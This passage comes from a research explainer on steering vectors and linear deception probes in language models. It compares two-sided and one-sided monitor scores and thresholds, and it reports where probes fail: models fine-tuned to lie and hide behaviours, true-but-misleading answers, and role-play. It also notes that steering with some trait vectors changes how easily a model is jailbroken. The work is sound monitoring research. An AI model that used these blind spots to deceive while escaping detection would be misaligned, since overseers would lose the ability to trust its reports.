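They steered individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (favoring the short term), refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected three inverted vectors and three regular ones. One inverted vector in Qwen distinguished wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it steadily reduced wealth-seeking.

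Torop and colleagues measured how steering one head changed the readings of later heads that also detected the concept. Regular vectors generally raised these readings, while inverted ones lowered them. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors as regular or inverted. They don't claim that this pattern explains the inversion. One possible explanation is that some heads suppress a trait when they detect it.

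This matters because a common steering method selects the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all in the same direction. Torop and colleagues reversed the push for heads their test identified as inverted. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, including all 20 in Gemma and Olmo, by 0.9% to 138%. They chose the 90 vectors for their strong effects, so they can't be used to estimate how common inversion is. Still, the improvement suggests it is common enough to weaken ordinary steering.

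A vector can also have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on particular inputs, which researchers call anti-steerable examples. Torop and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which these examples made up 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the model, dataset and layer. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study but gives the range as 30% to 50%.

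Researchers can predict some of these failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found that the gap between the positive and negative averages didn't predict steering success. These findings are compatible because a large gap doesn't separate the groups well if the examples within each group vary even more.

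These reversals show that the direction that best detects a trait may not increase it, so researchers have to test the sign of a vector before they interpret the effect of subtracting it. None of them shows that a trait and its opposite are independent.

### Ceilings, curves and mixed concepts

Even when two opposite traits lie on a single axis, steering can seem to work in only one direction if the model is already near one end. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) measured how common this is by adding vectors for 53 traits to two models. The paper classified a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if the model showed it less at first and steering increased it, and intractable if steering failed.

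| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, excluding "evil" | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The natural traits were mostly desirable. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of 17 possible therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones was. All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as being ethical and goal-oriented, were also natural.

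When subtracting a bad trait doesn't increase its good counterpart, the good trait may already have been near its maximum score. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing traits with moderate starting scores, or situations that tend to elicit misbehavior. But a ceiling doesn't explain every weak effect. Feng and colleagues found that adding the self-interest vector twice raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8, and they attribute the small increase to safety training.

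Safety training can also prevent researchers from extracting a vector. The gpt-oss model refused to write the evil examples that Zeng and colleagues needed, so they extracted an evil vector from a modified copy with weaker safeguards. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 61.6 out of 100. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the direction.

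A second explanation is that later layers don't respond in proportion to the size of the added vector. Suppose adding α times a vector changes a trait's score by α - α²/2. Adding the vector once raises the score by 0.5, but subtracting it once lowers the score by 1.5. Adding it twice has no net effect, and adding it three times lowers the score by 1.5. A curved response along a single axis can therefore produce unequal effects from adding and subtracting, a peak at moderate strength, and a reversal at high strength.

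Azizi and colleagues looked for such curvature in three models by calculating how sharply each model's predictions bend as the steering vector changes in different directions. The vector's components along the directions with the sharpest bends typically made up about 1% to 5% of its squared length. Removing these components improved steering in all 25 conditions in which the models wrote full replies.

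They also report that steering along only these directions reversed the intended behavior for 53% to 100% of inputs. That figure is harder to interpret because they count an input as reversed whenever the steered model gives the undesired word a higher probability than the desired one, even if the model already did so without steering. A vector with no effect could therefore appear to reverse many inputs.

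A third explanation is that the examples differ in more than the intended trait. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B less sycophantic without making it cold. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
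| Add warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Do both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Do both, after orthogonalizing the vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Subtracting sycophancy lowered the model's warmth by 35 points, and adding the ordinary warmth vector restored only 3.5 of them. If warmth is part of what people want from a candid advisor, subtraction removed some of the good trait along with the bad one.

The last row uses a change of coordinates that gives each trait its own axis. It isn't clear why this helped, because under the published formulas, adding a fixed amount along a new axis is identical to adding the original vector. The improvement probably came from using different strengths, which would still be useful but wouldn't show that the method had separated the two concepts.

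Trait names can hide such mixtures. In the experiments with trained amplifiers and suppressors, making Llama less agreeable made it more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers' definition of agreeableness included altruism as well as going along with people, which may explain why the model became more willing rather than less. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors for several other traits partly overlap the refusal direction, so steering with them changes how easy a model is to jailbreak.

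### Choosing an intervention

Ablation is a sensible starting point when the goal is only to remove a trait, because it subtracts only as much of the trait as each activation contains. If two replies have deception strengths of 1 and 0.3, subtracting 1 from each leaves them at 0 and -0.7, while ablation leaves both at 0.

Ablation assumes that zero is neutral, which isn't always true. Ogasawara and colleagues use a more flexible formula, similar to the affine edit for refusal:

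x + ((t - x)·u)u

Here u is a unit vector in the trait's direction, and t is an activation with the desired amount of the trait. The formula moves every activation to the same position along u. Ogasawara and colleagues choose t from the range between the averages for a trait and its opposite. Someone who wants only to remove a trait could use the neutral average instead. In their tests, the formula changed behavior about as well as ordinary steering did, but it has the advantage of making the final amount of the trait predictable.

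Subtraction makes the most sense when training has added a roughly known amount of a trait, as in Anthropic's experiments. Developers who control the training can try adding the vector during training instead. In either case, they should find the range of strengths at which the vector works. For one power-seeking vector, Ogasawara and colleagues found that the effect of subtraction leveled off at a strength of about -0.6 and the effect of addition peaked at about 0.5. Subtracting more than 0.6 would have risked damaging the text for little benefit. The leveling off could mean that the trait was gone, as expected under the independent account, or that the score could go no lower.

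To produce the good trait, the safest approach is to remove the bad trait and then set the good one, using a separate vector from neutral text to text with the good trait. In the two-dimensional example, setting deception to 0 and then honesty to 1 moves every text to (1,0). On a single axis, the same two steps move every text to 1. The approach therefore works with either geometry, provided that the neutral point and both directions are accurate.

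Steering with two vectors at once can weaken one or both traits. Zeng and colleagues added vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B at their highest strength. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both were much weaker than when the researchers steered toward each one alone. None of those 40 pairs included a natural trait, only steerable ones, but adding a natural trait changes little anyway. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared several ways of combining vectors and found that both the traits and the coherence of the text weakened as the number of vectors grew.

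The same paper found that vectors often had much weaker effects on tasks such as summarizing and writing emails than on the prompts used to create them. Developers should therefore test a vector on the task they care about, and rate the quality of the text as well as each trait.

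## Can a single score monitor both a trait and its opposite?

A linear monitor takes the dot product of each token's activation with a probe vector, averages the results over a reply, and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold by running the monitor on ordinary text. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sets the threshold to flag 1% of answers to the everyday instructions in Alpaca.

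A probe's vector determines what its score measures, and changing the threshold only changes how often the alarm goes off. If the vector came from subtracting activations on honest text from activations on deceptive text, honesty lowers the score at any threshold. Latent Guard, the safeguard against harmful requests, has the same property because it compares each request with both a harmful and a harmless cluster.

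### What a low score means

A two-sided score contrasts a trait with its opposite, and a one-sided score contrasts it with neutral text. If the trait and its opposite lie on a single axis, the probes for both scores point the same way, so the choice between them hardly matters. The table shows how the scores differ if honesty and deception are independent.

| Text | Two-sided score (deception minus honesty) | One-sided score (deception only) |
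|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | -1 | 0 |
| Bread recipe | 0 | 0 |
| True but misleading answer | 0 | 1 |
| Outright lie | 1 | 1 |

The one-sided score detects the misleading answer but doesn't distinguish a candid answer from a recipe, so a low score isn't evidence of honesty. The two-sided score identifies the candid answer but misses the misleading one, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. An answer can also be somewhat deceptive and still have a negative two-sided score. For example, honesty of 1 and deception of 0.6 give a score of -0.4.

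People's lies are often mostly true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars based their accounts partly on events they had experienced.

Averaging over a reply makes such cases harder to detect, even on a single axis. If 180 tokens of a 200-token reply score -1 and the 20 misleading ones score 1, the average is -0.8, which looks honest. A one-sided score would give the 180 tokens 0 instead, so the average would be 0.1, which looks neutral. Scoring each sentence separately would make the misleading part easier to see.

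### Two scores and two thresholds

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 answers, of which 60,000 are candid, 39,000 show neither honesty nor deception, and 1,000 (1%) are deceptive. Half of the deceptive answers are lies and half are misleading truths. The deception score exceeds its threshold for 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of the rest. The honesty score exceeds its threshold for 90% of the answers that contain honest statements, which are the candid answers and misleading truths, and for 10% of the rest. If the two scores' errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

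| Deception score | Honesty score | Likely meaning | Answers | Actually deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Lie | 861 | 450 (52%) |
| High | High | Misleading truth | 1,029 | 450 (44%) |
| Low | High | Candid answer | 57,371 | 50 (0.1%) |
| Low | Low | Neither | 40,739 | 50 (0.1%) |

The deception score raises 1,890 alarms, of which 990 (52%) are false, even though only 1% of non-deceptive answers trigger an alarm. If just 0.1% of the answers were deceptive, about 92% of the alarms would be false.

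A low deception score is almost no evidence of candor. Candid answers make up 60% of all answers and 60.5% of those with a low deception score. Among low-deception answers that also have a high honesty score, the share is 93%.

Suppose the company instead used one two-sided score that also flagged 90% of lies and 1% of neutral answers. It would catch 450 lies but only about five misleading truths, because misleading truths score like neutral text. Candid answers would trigger almost no alarms, because they score on the opposite side of neutral from lies. Someone who reviewed only the alarms might prefer this score, since about 46% of them would be false, a slightly smaller share than with the one-sided score. But the monitor would miss more than half of the deception.

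### Deception probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

Most published deception probes are two-sided. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements after instructing it to be either honest or deceptive, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. They reported that the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive role-play and 1% of ordinary answers.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% detection rate only by copying what looks like a calibration error. The published code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across the ordinary replies, rather than from each reply's average score. Correcting this reduced detection to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports 86.7% for its own version of the probe, with an AUROC of 0.963. A probe can therefore rank replies well even though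 its detection rate depends heavily on how the threshold is set.

Cooney and colleagues also tested the probe on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged) was 0.84. They then fine-tuned two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to hide behaviors such as tailoring answers to the user's gender while denying knowledge of it. To check that these models were lying rather than mistaken, they kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

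The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, barely above chance, on these trained liars. If the threshold still flagged 1% of honest answers, the share of lies detected would have fallen from about 71% to 5%. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated them well.

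The probe was also at chance when the researchers only prompted a model to conceal the user's gender, so fine-tuning wasn't the only cause. Another probe, which read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted model and a median of 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers, includes lies told for several reasons. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes in Mistral Small 3.1 24B on four parts of that collection. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe at two depths and the AUROC range for a probe trained on the same kind of lie.

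| Lie | One-fifth of the way through the model | Two-thirds of the way | Trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The last column suggests that the model's activations contain enough information to detect each kind of lie, though those probes read activations after a follow-up question. An AUROC of 0.13 means the ordinary probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its sign would help with that kind of lie but ruin its performance on false claims about the model itself. A more complex probe that included products of pairs of activation values did slightly worse on average (0.42 versus 0.47), so the ordinary probe's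 poor performance isn't only because it is linear.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the lies in the bottom row. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations.

They also built a two-sided score by having the model play characters who pretend not to know things and others who are honest about what they know. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, the score caught 88% of the lies but also flagged 95% of the honest denials of knowledge. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. The score seems to measure whether a reply denies knowledge more than whether the denial is a lie.

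An honest-versus-deceptive probe had the opposite problem. Its AUROC on these lies was 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 at the threshold set on ordinary answers. Al Zami and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each dataset that flagged 1% of its honest answers. Across the six detectors they compared this way, the highest share of lies caught on any model was 47%.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) suggest using a different probe for each kind of deception. In Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC of the standard honest-versus-deceptive probe ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. They then varied the pair of instructions that defined the contrast.

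| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best of 16 kinds of deception for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe using the data they tested it on. In a fairer test, they generated examples of each kind of deception and used the probes designed for each kind. These probes beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 kinds.

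Other evidence suggests that one direction can't capture all the information about deception in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. They found 20 directions in a 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. Many directions can carry overlapping information about the same text, so these may not represent separate kinds of deception.

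### False alarms on fiction and honest answers

A 1% false-alarm rate on Alpaca doesn't guarantee a similar rate on other harmless text. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many pieces of fiction. Most Alpaca answers are ordinary responses to instructions, which may resemble candid answers more than they resemble stories.

The standard probe also flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when a model played a Boeing spokesperson. The prompt told the model to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information, and then asked about software problems with the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. A probe built from instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

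The problem may come from the contrast used to train the probe. When a model follows an instruction to be honest, it is both truthful and obedient, so the probe can learn to detect either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

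One similar test made false answers more likely than true ones, and another made them match the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions.

Many of the earlier probes also failed to flag false statements from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Whether probes should flag these statements depends on the definition of a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when it acts as an ordinary assistant, but a model openly playing a flat-earther isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone.

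*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a probe can score below chance even when the model's activations still contain the correct answer. If the correct answer in training is always the one the model is supposed to give, the probe may learn to detect the prescribed answer. Its ranking then reverses when the model is supposed to lie. The paper recommends training on both truthful and deceptive contexts when labeled examples are available.

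### Should the comparison text be honest or neutral?

None of these studies used the same deceptive examples to train two probes, one against honest text and one against neutral text. The closest is a study of truth, in which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared probes trained only on true and false statements with a three-way method that combined separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither".

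The two-way probes could answer "neither" when a prediction was uncertain, but they still often labeled statements about invented places and medicines as true or false with high confidence. The three-way method classified statements much more accurately. These results are evidence against treating the middle of a two-sided score as a reliable sign of neutral text.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having separate scores, because the three-way method was also trained on invented statements and the two-way probes weren't.

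The choice between ordinary factual answers and deliberately honest ones may matter less for simple factual questions. Long and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest barely changed a model's activations, so the two kinds of answer should produce similar probes. Fiction, recipes and partial answers would better test the difference.

### When a judge and a projection disagree

In a 2026 experiment, a student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user always said they believed a wrong answer. One version rewarded only correct answers. Another also subtracted a penalty based on a second language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how much the model's explanation deferred to the user.

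The student then tested each version on 200 new questions. The judge rated the replies, and the student measured how far their activations lay along a sycophancy persona vector at layer 20. The table shows the changes from the original model.

| Reward | Judge's deference score | Sycophancy projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | -2.97 | -0.06 |
| Correct answers, deference penalty (run 1) | -4.43 | +0.29 |
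| Correct answers, deference penalty (run 2) | -7.48 | +0.22 |
| Correct answers, deference and projection penalties | -1.69 | -2.76 |

With the deference penalty, the judge's score fell while the projection rose slightly, by about 0.10 to 0.13 of the standard deviation among the original model's replies.

In the first run, the original model's activations showed almost the same increase (+0.32) when it processed the trained model's replies. The increase therefore came from the text, which the judge and the projection scored in opposite directions. This result isn't evidence that the trained model stayed sycophantic internally while writing less deferential text.

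The projection and the judge may disagree partly because the projection is a two-sided score. The persona vector contrasted instructions to flatter, agree and please with instructions to be accurate and balanced, while the judge rated only deference. The projection could have risen because the replies were less balanced in style, even if they were no more deferential. The student didn't measure the two ends separately, so this is only a possibility.

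The last row gives a more direct reason to be cautious about low scores. Penalizing the projection as well lowered it by more than one standard deviation, but the change in deference wasn't statistically significant, so the much lower sycophancy score didn't show that the model had become more candid. The experiment covered only one model, one trait and one kind of question, and the student repeated only the version with the deference penalty.

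### When one score is enough

One score is simpler to build than two. For a model whose activations have 8,192 numbers, a linear probe needs 8,192 weights and a constant, while two probes need twice as many. Two scores also need neutral examples and two thresholds, and testing them properly takes text that shows both traits.

A two-sided score can be more accurate than a one-sided score when the traits are independent. Suppose an honest answer and a lie differ by 1 on both the honesty and deception scores, and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two answers are then two standard deviations apart on the deception score. On deception minus honesty, they differ by 2 and the error grows to 0.71, so they are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The honesty score provides this extra evidence as long as every answer is clearly honest or clearly deceptive.

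Combining directions doesn't always improve accuracy. Al Zami and colleagues summed two directions, one for whether the model knew the answer and one based on honest and deceptive characters. In Llama, the average AUROC was 0.906 for the sum and 0.899 for the character direction alone, a difference too small to show which is better. When they tested the scores on other kinds of lies, adding the knowledge direction helped in Mistral and Qwen but hurt in Gemma. The sum is a single score, so these results don't show how well two separate thresholds would work.

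A single score is probably good enough for ranking answers to yes-or-no questions when the model knows the facts and a person will review the answers it flags. It is a poor choice for sales conversations or open-ended advice, where an answer can be true but misleading. A low deception score is also a poor reason to let an answer skip review.

To test a two-sided monitor, developers can add two kinds of text to the usual honest answers and lies: answers that are true but misleading, and neutral text on the same topics. One score may be enough if the misleading answers score like the lies, but the monitor needs a separate deception score if they score like the neutral text.
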